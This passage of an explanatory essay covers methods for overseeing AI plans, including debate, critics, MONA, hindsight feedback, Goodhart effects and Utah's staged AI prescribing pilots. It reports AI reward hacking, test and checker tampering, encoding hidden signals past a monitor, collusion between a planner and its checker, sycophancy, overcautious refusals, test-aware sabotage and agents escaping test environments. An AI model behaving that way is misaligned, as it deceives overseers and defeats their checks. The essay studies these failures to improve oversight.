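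The critique helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. In those pairings, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judges hardly ever rejected more of the right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but overseers could test a critic in advance by seeing whether it finds faults they would miss and whether they check what it tells them.

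In earlier studies that Elasky and colleagues review, AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but they also produced work that was harder to criticise. It's therefore unclear whether critics will keep pace with planners as both improve.

Weak judges may also do better when their AI advisers cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI consultants work through their disagreements step by step until they agree. The weakest judge did 6.3 percentage points better with the cooperative format, while two stronger judges did about 3 points worse. A human facing a superhuman planner would be a very weak judge, so this counts in favour of cooperation. But the consultants' agreement should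 reassure overseers only if at least one consultant is honest.

### Persuasion without information

All these methods end with a person reading something an AI wrote, and AI systems have become very good at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A system that can do this could presumably also make a report on a dangerous plan sound reassuring. After reading the report, the overseers might wrongly feel that they understood the plan much better.

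Debate's supporters can reply that persuasive skill is dangerous mainly when only one side has it. Carro and colleagues' results fit this, since people learned nothing on average from a single adviser but did learn from two opposed ones. But equal skill doesn't ensure that the truth wins. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could open with a falsehood that the judge already believes and that no short argument would correct. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical AI judges, outnumbered members were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models.

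Overseers can also ask for reports that leave less room for rhetoric. They could require the AI to predict specific measurements, and ask a critic to name the assumption most likely to fail. A false prediction can still mislead them, but they can check it against what happens, which they can't do with vague reassurance.

### Checkers that fail together with the planner

An AI checker might overlook the same danger as the planner. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10 per cent of dangerous plans. Only 0.1 per cent will get past all three if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent will if the checkers all miss the same plans. In that case, the second and third checkers add nothing. Debate doesn't remove this problem, because a debater can't raise a danger that neither debater can see.

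One option is to have several different systems check the plan. In one test by Carro and colleagues, group discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied AI judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but didn't help seven copies of the same model. The benefit of variety is limited, though, because a useful checker has to be about as capable as the planner, only a few such systems exist at any time, and developers train them on much of the same text. They could all miss a danger that depends on facts nobody has written down.

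The checker might also see the danger and keep quiet. In another entry in his list, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants to make staples and designs tiny machines, and a second AI that secretly wants to make paperclips and checks the design. The designer could hide code in the machines for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs, and write the code so that the checker can see this. Both AIs would gain if the checker approved the design, and the human overseers wouldn't know about the deal because they couldn't read the code.

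In a debate, one side's win is the other's loss, so the two systems have nothing to gain from a deal during it. Yudkowsky's deal is about what happens afterwards. It requires both systems to want something beyond winning, to recognise this in each other, and to be confident that the other will keep the deal. Each requirement makes the deal less likely, and overseers can add obstacles by choosing a checker from a different developer and preventing private messages between the systems. They can also include plans with known flaws to see whether the checker reports them. A checker that recognised these tests would pass them, so a good record is weaker evidence when the checker is more capable.

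A checker that is very different from the planner may lack knowledge that the planner relies on. In a 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano described the opposite arrangement, in which the planner and checker share one network and see the same data. This should give the checker access to whatever the planner learns, but it also makes the two more likely to miss the same things, and it doesn't ensure that the checker uses what it has access to. Christiano said his own research was about cases where the planner implicitly understands a plan's consequences and the checker answers questions without drawing on that understanding. In such a case, the vault's predictor would register the theft, but the checker would still answer that the diamond was in the room.

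## Should an AI be rewarded for plans people approve or for how they turn out?

An AI's plans depend on how it is trained as well as on who checks them. In reinforcement learning, developers let an AI try something, give the attempt a score called a reward, and adjust the AI so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. To train an AI to plan, they could carry out its plans and reward good results, or they could ask people to judge each plan in advance and reward the plans those people approve.

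Rewarding results lets an AI find strategies that nobody anticipated. AlphaGo went beyond its human examples this way, and its reward, winning, was exactly what DeepMind wanted. Outside games, a measured result is usually only a stand-in for what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

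An engineer who had to approve the new thresholds in advance might well refuse. But an AI that needs approval can learn to produce whatever people like to read. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its chatbot model GPT-4o and found that it had become extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, the model replied "That's incredibly powerful", according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training AI on people's ratings.

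### The best-looking of 1,000 plans

Rewarding approval favours overrated plans even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a reviewer gives each plan a score

*S* = *V* + *E*

where *V* is the plan's true value and *E* is the reviewer's error. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent. The reviewer is therefore right on average and overrates plans as often as underrating them.

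A high score can come from a good plan, a generous error, or some of each. Since *V* and *E* have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, on average each accounts for half of it. The expected true value of a plan with score *S* is *S*/2. More generally, it is

*S* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose the reviewer scores 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score. The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6, and the winning plan's true value is about 2.3. The reviewer's scores are unbiased across all plans, but the chosen plan's score is about twice its true value.

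*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The effect is mild in this example. A plan picked at random would have an expected value of 0, and even a perfect reviewer's choice would have an expected value of only 3.24. The chosen plan has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worse than average.

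The reviewer can correct the overestimate by halving every score, but the same plan still comes first. Correcting the scores can change the ranking only if some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange one scores 4.6 with an error variance of 3. Their expected true values are 2.4 and 1.15, so the reviewer should choose the familiar plan. To make this correction, the reviewer needs to know roughly how wrong they tend to be about strange plans, and with a superhuman planner they may have no idea.

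### When large errors are common

A normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one plan in 100 has a flaw that lowers its true value by 5 points. Reviewers miss the flaw and are so impressed by the plan that they add 10 points to its score.

If the reviewers choose from 10 plans, there is a 90 per cent chance that none has the flaw, and the expected true value of their choice is about 0.5. If they choose from 1,000 plans, about 10 will have the flaw, and they will almost certainly choose one of those. The expected true value of their choice then falls to about −3.9, which is much worse than if they had picked a plan at random.

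El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pursuing a measure depends critically on how common large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), pursuing the measure remains useful if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, a very high score is most likely due to one huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that in many such cases the gain in true value shrinks to zero as the score rises.

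Nobody knows how reviewers' errors about superhuman plans are distributed. Experiments that count how many bad plans people approve don't show how bad the worst of those plans could be. Training also searches far more than 1,000 possibilities, so even very rare errors could determine what an AI learns.

### Approval training and convincing mistakes

Developers usually train a second model to predict people's ratings and then reward the chatbot according to those predictions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this kind of training made wrong answers more convincing. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

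After the models were trained, people approved their work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one version of the reward and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The story model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model, which was rewarded for passing two simple tests, wrote tangled code that could pass all the tests its reviewers thought of and still be wrong.

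Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories very short. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model didn't have enough of the story to work out the answer. The model that supplied the reward saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When the three researchers supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

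Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) has since set out conditions under which people's preferences push a model towards uncritical agreement. But the 2024 figures are little evidence of how much ordinary training makes models mislead people.

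They may be more relevant to superhuman plans. The reward model had to judge answers about a story it couldn't read, so it was in much the same position as the householder with the air conditioner. The critics corrected this by supplying the story, but nobody can supply facts that people have yet to discover.

### Rewarding each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way of rewarding approval that discourages long strategies people don't understand. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval": the training is short-sighted, but the person giving approval looks ahead. It works as follows:

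1. The AI takes one step of a task.
2. An overseer judges how useful the step is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The computer adds this approval to any reward the step earned immediately, and adjusts the AI according to the total.
4. The AI takes the next step, and the process repeats. Later rewards never count towards earlier steps.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learns to choose its first step to maximise

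*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the immediate reward and the other terms are the rewards it can expect later. With MONA it learns to maximise

*r*₁ + *a*₁

where *a*₁ is the overseer's approval of the first step. Suppose that blocking a camera now makes a large reward possible ten steps later. Ordinary training reinforces blocking the camera because of that later reward. MONA reinforces it only if it looked like a good idea to the overseer.

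MONA could help even with tricks that nobody has thought of. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that is rewarded for making money and discovers that it can send out malicious software. Its overseers scan all outgoing code. Ordinary training could teach the AI to compress the software so that the scanner misses it, because that brings more profit later. With MONA, compressing it earns the AI no extra reward unless it makes the step look more useful to the overseers, who don't need to have foreseen the trick.

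Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards influence earlier steps.

In one environment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, and then for code that passed them. If the task is to tell whether a triangle has two equal sides, a model can write ten correct tests that all have the answer "true", and a program that always returns "true" will pass them. Ordinary training taught the model this sort of trick. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

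In another environment, the model had to rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each one using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. A Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the model described as "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. The ordinarily trained model made better decisions than should have been possible without nationality, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model trained with MONA made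 decisions about as good as the financial information alone allowed, and changing the nationality did not change them.

The remaining environment was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's data for a version that used a neural network. The agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA, under which it behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

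These experiments support the basic idea, but the environments were built to show the problem. The two with language models had only two steps each, and in the grid the overseer's approval came from a perfect calculation. Heath replaced it with simple models that had to learn what to approve. The best agent trained with them never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It could hardly push a box into a hole, so it had little chance to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so it remains unclear whether an imperfect overseer could train a useful agent this way.

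### What MONA gives up

An AI trained with MONA can still do better than its overseers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if an expert can accurately judge how much each possible step would help, always choosing the best-rated step gives results at least as good as the expert's own. They also prove that perfect approval would lead to the best possible strategy. In practice, the AI misses strategies whose value people can't see in advance. The team thinks learning AlphaGo's move 37 with MONA would be difficult, and perhaps impossible. Rejecting whatever nobody understands has a similar drawback, but with MONA the AI never learns to propose such plans at all.

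In January 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious damage. They meant it for much more capable systems. Its drawbacks are easiest to justify when overseers can't trust their measurements of the results.

Basing approval on what actually happens might recover more of the lost performance, but it can also reward the model for sending hidden signals. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on the copy's decision instead of asking for a prediction. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval from a prediction market could fail in a similar way. Traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict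 a high reward, and raise the price without reporting the problem.

MONA also doesn't prevent an AI from fooling the overseer in a single step, as a chatbot can do by flattering a user in one reply. Developers have to keep the steps small enough for people to judge properly. But a complete written plan, such as one for a 30-week vaccination campaign, counts as one step if overseers approve it as a whole. The AI would then be rewarded for writing a document that looks good, which brings back the problem with picking the best-looking of 1,000 plans.

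Approving the campaign week by week would be safer, because training would not reward the AI for the eventual result of a series of innocent-looking steps. This gives some protection against plans like Armstrong's list of errands, but not a guarantee. An AI might pursue a goal it acquired elsewhere in its training over many steps, or happen to take the first step of a harmful strategy because that step looked useful.

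### Showing raters the consequences first

The opposite approach is to let people see how advice turns out before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this hindsight feedback. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so an AI simulates them.

The main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), but none of the three on sale has it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. This made the customer happy at the end of the conversation, when the rating took place. In hindsight training, a simulated customer decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and only then rates the assistant. The assistant trained this way admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

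The researchers measured how well customers actually did. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. As training on immediate ratings went on, the ratings rose but this score fell below zero, whereas both rose with hindsight training.

They then had 200 people use the assistants, half using an assistant trained one way and half using one trained the other way. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after finding out whether a product they had bought was suitable.

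| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at first, so their immediate ratings didn't show which was worse. This result is good evidence that hindsight improves feedback when the consequences are simple and the simulator predicts them correctly. In the training, the simulator could work from a complete table of the products' features, but no such table exists for the effects of a new medicine or economic policy.

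Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the AI's own world model simulates the outcome. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can raise those expectations by lying. The simulated outcome of a purchase depends on the product, not on what the assistant said about it, so the assistant gains nothing by misdescribing it.

That removes the incentive to lie, but the simulator's errors can still do damage. If they replace the reviewer's errors as *E* in the earlier calculation, training will favour plans that turn out better in the simulator than they would in reality.

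Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback because rewarding consequences can teach an AI multi-step strategies that nobody understands. Their loan experiment with the fixed copy supports this. They would rather keep approval in advance and use other methods, such as AI critics, to counter flattery and lies. Their approach seems better when people can judge small steps but nobody trusts the simulator. Hindsight feedback is better for a shopping assistant, because a single lie can cause the harm and the facts are easy to look up.

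### A theorem about rewarding results

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough AI rewarded only for results will cause a catastrophe unless its reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. They define a catastrophe as a result below some safety threshold that lies between two outcomes. The better outcome comes from an AI that acts without knowing anything, such as an untrained robot, which will probably fall over. The much worse one comes from a very capable AI that pursues a goal unrelated to anything people value, and could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

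The theorem has these conditions:

- Developers fix the reward before the AI learns about the world, and the reward depends only on the outcome.
- The AI knows how the world works and chooses whatever gives the highest expected reward.
- The true value of each possible outcome is independent of the value of every other outcome, and all the values come from the same distribution.
- The values of outcomes are unrelated to which outcomes the AI is able to bring about.

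If all this holds and the AI still stays above the safety threshold, the reward must contain at least

*D* / *p*

bits of information about what people value. Here *p* is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. *D* measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. If *t* is the safety threshold and *q* is a measure of how well the AI would do with an unrelated goal (its average result plus half the standard deviation), then

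*D* = *t* log₂(*t*/*q*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *q*))

A simple case shows why the information has to be multiplied by 1/*p*. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group is achievable. The AI knows which one, but the developers don't. The AI will choose the outcome in that group with the highest reward. To be reasonably sure that this outcome is safe, the developers need a reward that usually ranks a safe outcome first in each of the million groups, so they need a million times as much information as they would for one group.

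The size of the result depends on numbers nobody has measured. With *t* = 0.5, *q* = 0.001 and *p* of one in a billion, *D* is about 4, and the reward needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is far less than the text developers use to train a large language model. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is vastly higher, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. For *D* to be that large, safe outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare among all possible ones, which may be true but isn't established by the theorem.

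The most doubtful condition is that the values of different outcomes are independent. People's values follow patterns, so someone who learns that one famine is bad can infer that the next will be bad too. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The AI can then generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a particular group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if one group were as broad as "everyone stays alive and free", a capable AI could almost always reach some outcome in it, and the requirement would be small. The theorem is a serious warning about very capable AI with a fixed goal, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

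The theorem also doesn't cover rewards for the actions themselves, such as an overseer's approval in MONA. This favours approval, though a method can fall outside the theorem and still be unsafe. The theorem doesn't establish whether today's AI systems are safe either. Developers usually stop training early and then leave the system fixed, so it isn't explicitly maximising a reward when people use it.

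Marklund and colleagues' other main result is that limiting an AI's capability can make an imperfect reward useful. They let the AI pursue its reward but penalise it for behaving differently from an AI that knows nothing. However little information the developers can supply, some combination of reward and penalty strength makes the AI do better than one that knows nothing. This requires only that the numbers of outcomes and strategies are finite, and that some of the best uninformed strategies may turn out better than others. The researchers call this "Goldilocks' Law" because too much capability leads to catastrophe and too little achieves nothing.

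Goldilocks' Law shows that a suitable penalty exists, but not how to find it, and the improvement could be tiny. *Catastrophic Goodhart* finds that a penalty of the same mathematical kind doesn't solve the problem when large errors in the reward are common. The two results are compatible because Goldilocks' Law allows developers to choose a suitable reward, while real developers may be stuck with a bad one.

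Marklund and colleagues suggest that developers could also keep changing the reward while the AI works, correcting it when they see something they dislike. The AI could ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. This would require much less foresight than setting the reward in advance, but it helps only if people notice early mistakes and can recover from them.

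## When only the outcome shows the danger, can people find out safely?

Whether people can notice an AI's mistakes early and recover from them depends on the kind of harm as well as on how carefully they watch. Outcome review needs five things, and there is a well-known case of each one failing:

1. **People can see the harm.** For decades, refiners added lead to petrol. It slightly lowered the intelligence of millions of children, but no parent or doctor could see a few missing IQ points in one child.
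2. **They can trace it to the plan.** The painkiller Vioxx made heart attacks more likely. Heart attacks are common anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the drug. It was on sale for five years before a trial against a dummy pill exposed the problem in 2004.
3. **It appears quickly.** From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriages. Some of the daughters developed a rare cancer in their teens and twenties, and doctors made the connection only in 1971.
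4. **It is small enough to survive.** In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, expecting an explosion of about 6 megatons. It was 15 megatons, and the fallout reached inhabited islands. Larger errors could leave nobody to learn from them.
5. **People can reverse it.** In 1935 Australian researchers released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little about the beetles, poisoned native predators and spread across the north of the country. Nobody has found a way to remove them.

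How quickly a harm must appear for people to catch it in time depends on how fast the plan spreads. Suppose a treatment reaches 100 people in its first week, the weekly number doubles, and the harm takes eight weeks to show. By the time the first patients fall ill, 25,500 people have had the treatment. At a steady 100 people a week, 800 would have had it. If the overseers treat 100 people and then wait eight weeks, only those 100 will have had it. The overseers can therefore limit how many people the treatment harms before anyone notices, even though they can't change how it affects the body.

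### Ways to try a plan out

Simulation is usually the cheapest way to start. Overseers could simulate a vaccination campaign 10,000 times, with different strikes, storms and shortages, and see which combinations make it collapse without putting a real population at risk. But a simulation can't reveal an effect that its builders left out, like the stray electrical effects in Thompson's circuit. How realistic a system looks also doesn't show whether its actions have real consequences. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a generated landscape can look endless while running in a program that anyone can reset. A short command to a bank's computer looks much less impressive but can move real money.

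An isolated test uses the real thing in a closed setting, such as a vaccine in a dish of cells or an AI agent on a computer with no internet connection. Nobody has to model the physics or the software, so the test can reveal effects that a simulation would miss. According to Zhu and Cai, a controlled physical experiment can show that a system works in a particular apparatus. It usually doesn't show how the system would behave at a larger scale, with other equipment, during long unattended runs, or when something rare goes wrong.

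Isolation also removes the people and institutions through which many harms happen. A rumour that would start a bank run does nothing in a test with no depositors. Isolation can fail too, so a test can itself have consequences. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and affected outside systems.

A small trial puts the plan into the real world but limits how much it can affect. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a vending machine in its offices. Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with improved models and a second AI acting as chief executive, the business did much better. The same system then ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation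 5 and ordered live fish.

The Journal trial exposed the system's problems at a loss of only $1,000, which is what a small trial should do. The earlier results from Anthropic's own offices were misleading because they showed how the system coped with Anthropic's employees, and the journalists presumably treated it differently. Overseers who want to learn more from a trial should therefore vary the people and places involved, as Thompson proposed varying the chips and temperatures for his circuits.

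Pauses between stages can reveal slow harms only if each pause lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. Eight weeks is long enough to notice a rash, but the pause would have had to last about twenty years to reveal the harm from diethylstilbestrol. Overseers have to choose the length before they know which harm they are waiting for, and a long pause means more deaths if the plan would have saved lives. A pause also helps only if the plan's effects stop when people stop acting, whereas cane toads kept breeding after people stopped releasing them.

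Overseers can tolerate more mistakes when an AI's actions are reversible, although reversibility alone doesn't reveal what a plan will do. Some actions are harder to reverse than others. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make someone forget an email they have read. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a button that lets a person take over as proof that the person has effective control. They recommend widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover safely. Overseers should therefore test that they can restore a backup before they need it.

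Some changes are easy to reverse at first and hard to reverse later. A city that lets an AI run its power grid can switch back after a week. After fifteen years, many of the engineers who knew how to run the grid will have retired, and the city may have rebuilt the grid in ways that only the AI can manage, even though no one ever took an obviously irreversible step. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that humanity could lose control through growing dependence on AI, without any sudden disaster. Delegation alone wouldn't cause this, because people might keep the ability to take decisions back. People reviewing outcomes would have to measure whether that ability remained, even while everything was going well.

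### AI prescriptions for acne in Utah

A pilot in Utah combines several of these methods. An app from Nolla Health asks adults about their skin, scans their faces from five angles, and can prescribe an acne treatment in 10 to 15 minutes without a doctor's appointment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from approved options. It doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

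A physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), based on the company's own post, instead says that two physicians check each of the early prescriptions and that the later sample is 10 per cent of each month's prescriptions.

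The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. For the pilot to advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. If the company misses a target, the pilot doesn't advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office can end a pilot at any time.

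Acne creams suit this approach. If one irritates the skin, the patient can see the problem, usually within days or weeks, easily guess the cause, and stop using the cream. A wrong diagnosis is harder to catch. Some skin cancers look like a pimple that won't heal, and a patient might put acne cream on one for months without any side effects.

Physicians are supposed to look at every case in which a patient reports a side effect or the AI hands over to a person. The random sample therefore matters most for mistakes that nobody complains about. If the sample is 10 per cent and the AI makes *k* such mistakes, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

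0.9^*k*

If the AI makes ten mistakes, the sample has about a 35 per cent chance of missing them all. The AI would have to make 29 before the sample had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and the physician would still have to recognise the mistake.

The agreement target measures whether the AI does what physicians would do, not whether patients get better. That is reasonable for acne, because physicians know how to treat it. But it would be a poor test of a superhuman planner, which would lose marks whenever it was right and the physicians were wrong. Similarly, AlphaGo would have lost marks for move 37 if it had been scored on agreement with expert Go players.

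Even for ordinary medicine, the target is harder to interpret than it looks. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. For the rest, they asked for more information, which a second physician usually thought unnecessary. At least one of the two physicians accepted 97 per cent of the renewals, so some of the apparent errors were disagreements between doctors. However, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

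The AI declined to recommend renewal in 28 per cent of cases, and the physicians thought 31 per cent of those decisions were too cautious. One of the company's founders said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but the adjusted system would differ somewhat from the one the physicians checked. If developers keep improving an AI between stages, results from the early stages gradually become less informative.

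The state has since made it harder for Doctronic to leave the first stage. The AI originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines, and each group advances separately. This is an improvement because the original 250 could have included only a handful from the riskiest group.

In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it said it had heard about only after the launch. That month, Bressman (2026) argued in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that regulators should measure an AI's risks before deployment instead of discovering them after it causes harm. He worried about companies setting their own standards and promising to study the results later.

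The staged design partly answers this objection, because while a physician approves every prescription, the state can measure the AI's mistakes before they reach a patient. The state's AI office also says that both it and the agency that regulates the profession have to approve the safety targets. But Bressman is right that a trial on patients is no substitute for tests that could find the same faults without involving patients.

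The contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. This gives the company a reason to be careful and an injured patient some chance of compensation. This protection would be much weaker for a harm too large for any company to pay for.

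The office is less willing to test an AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. So far it has excluded controlled drugs from every prescribing pilot, and none of the pilots has covered emergency care. This rule is sensible, but it makes staged trials easiest to justify for plans where they are least needed.

### No failures in 300 trials

The acne pilot's second stage ends after 500 patients. If none of them comes to serious harm, a simple calculation gives an idea of how safe the treatment is. Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is

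(1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 1 per cent and *n* = 300, this is about 5 per cent. A failure rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore produce a clean record at most about one time in 20. Statisticians express this by giving an upper limit of about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. More generally, the upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is about

3 / *n*

and they call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

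After 100 patients without serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm is about 3 per cent, and after 500 it is about 0.6 per cent. If the app went on to treat 10,000 people, a rate of 0.6 per cent would mean 60 serious injuries. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 500.

For very dangerous plans, overseers would need impractically many trials. To show that the chance of disaster is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without a disaster. Even to show that it is no higher than 0.11 per cent, the danger rate in the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, they would need about 2,700 trouble-free plans.

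The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that somebody would notice a failure, and either assumption may be false. If 300 patients use the same AI in the same city during the same summer, their results provide a lot of evidence about that summer but almost none about winter. If the harm is like that of leaded petrol, all 300 trials could easily fail without anyone reporting it.

A plan can also behave differently at full scale than it did in trials. Suppose 300 towns try an AI's vaccination campaign, one after another, and it works in every one. Each town is short of nurses and borrows some from its neighbours. When the whole country starts the campaign on the same day, no neighbour has nurses to spare, and the plan fails everywhere. Any estimate based on the trials would apply only to towns running the campaign one at a time. Overseers who had noticed the borrowed nurses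 could have predicted the failure, so it is useful to study how a trial succeeded as well as whether it did.

### When the AI can tell a trial from the real thing

An AI that knows it is in a trial might behave well until the trial is over. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case in which a company gives an AI programmer 1,000 test tasks. If the company finds no deliberate security flaws, it uses the AI for 10,000 real tasks. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI wants to sabotage its work.

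If a hostile AI sabotaged 1 per cent of its tasks regardless of the circumstances, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be excellent evidence that the AI was safe. But a hostile AI that can recognise the tests will behave perfectly in all of them and start its sabotage afterwards. The company cannot learn from a clean record what such an AI will do in real use, however many tests it runs.

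Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. Kovařík and colleagues also mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink during testing but began rejecting it months after a software update. HP had programmed the delay, which made the change harder to detect.

People designed those tricks, but a similar result can arise without anyone intending it. Researchers were studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve. They wanted to remove the ones that copied themselves too fast, so they measured the copying rate during test periods. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly during the tests and fast the rest of the time.

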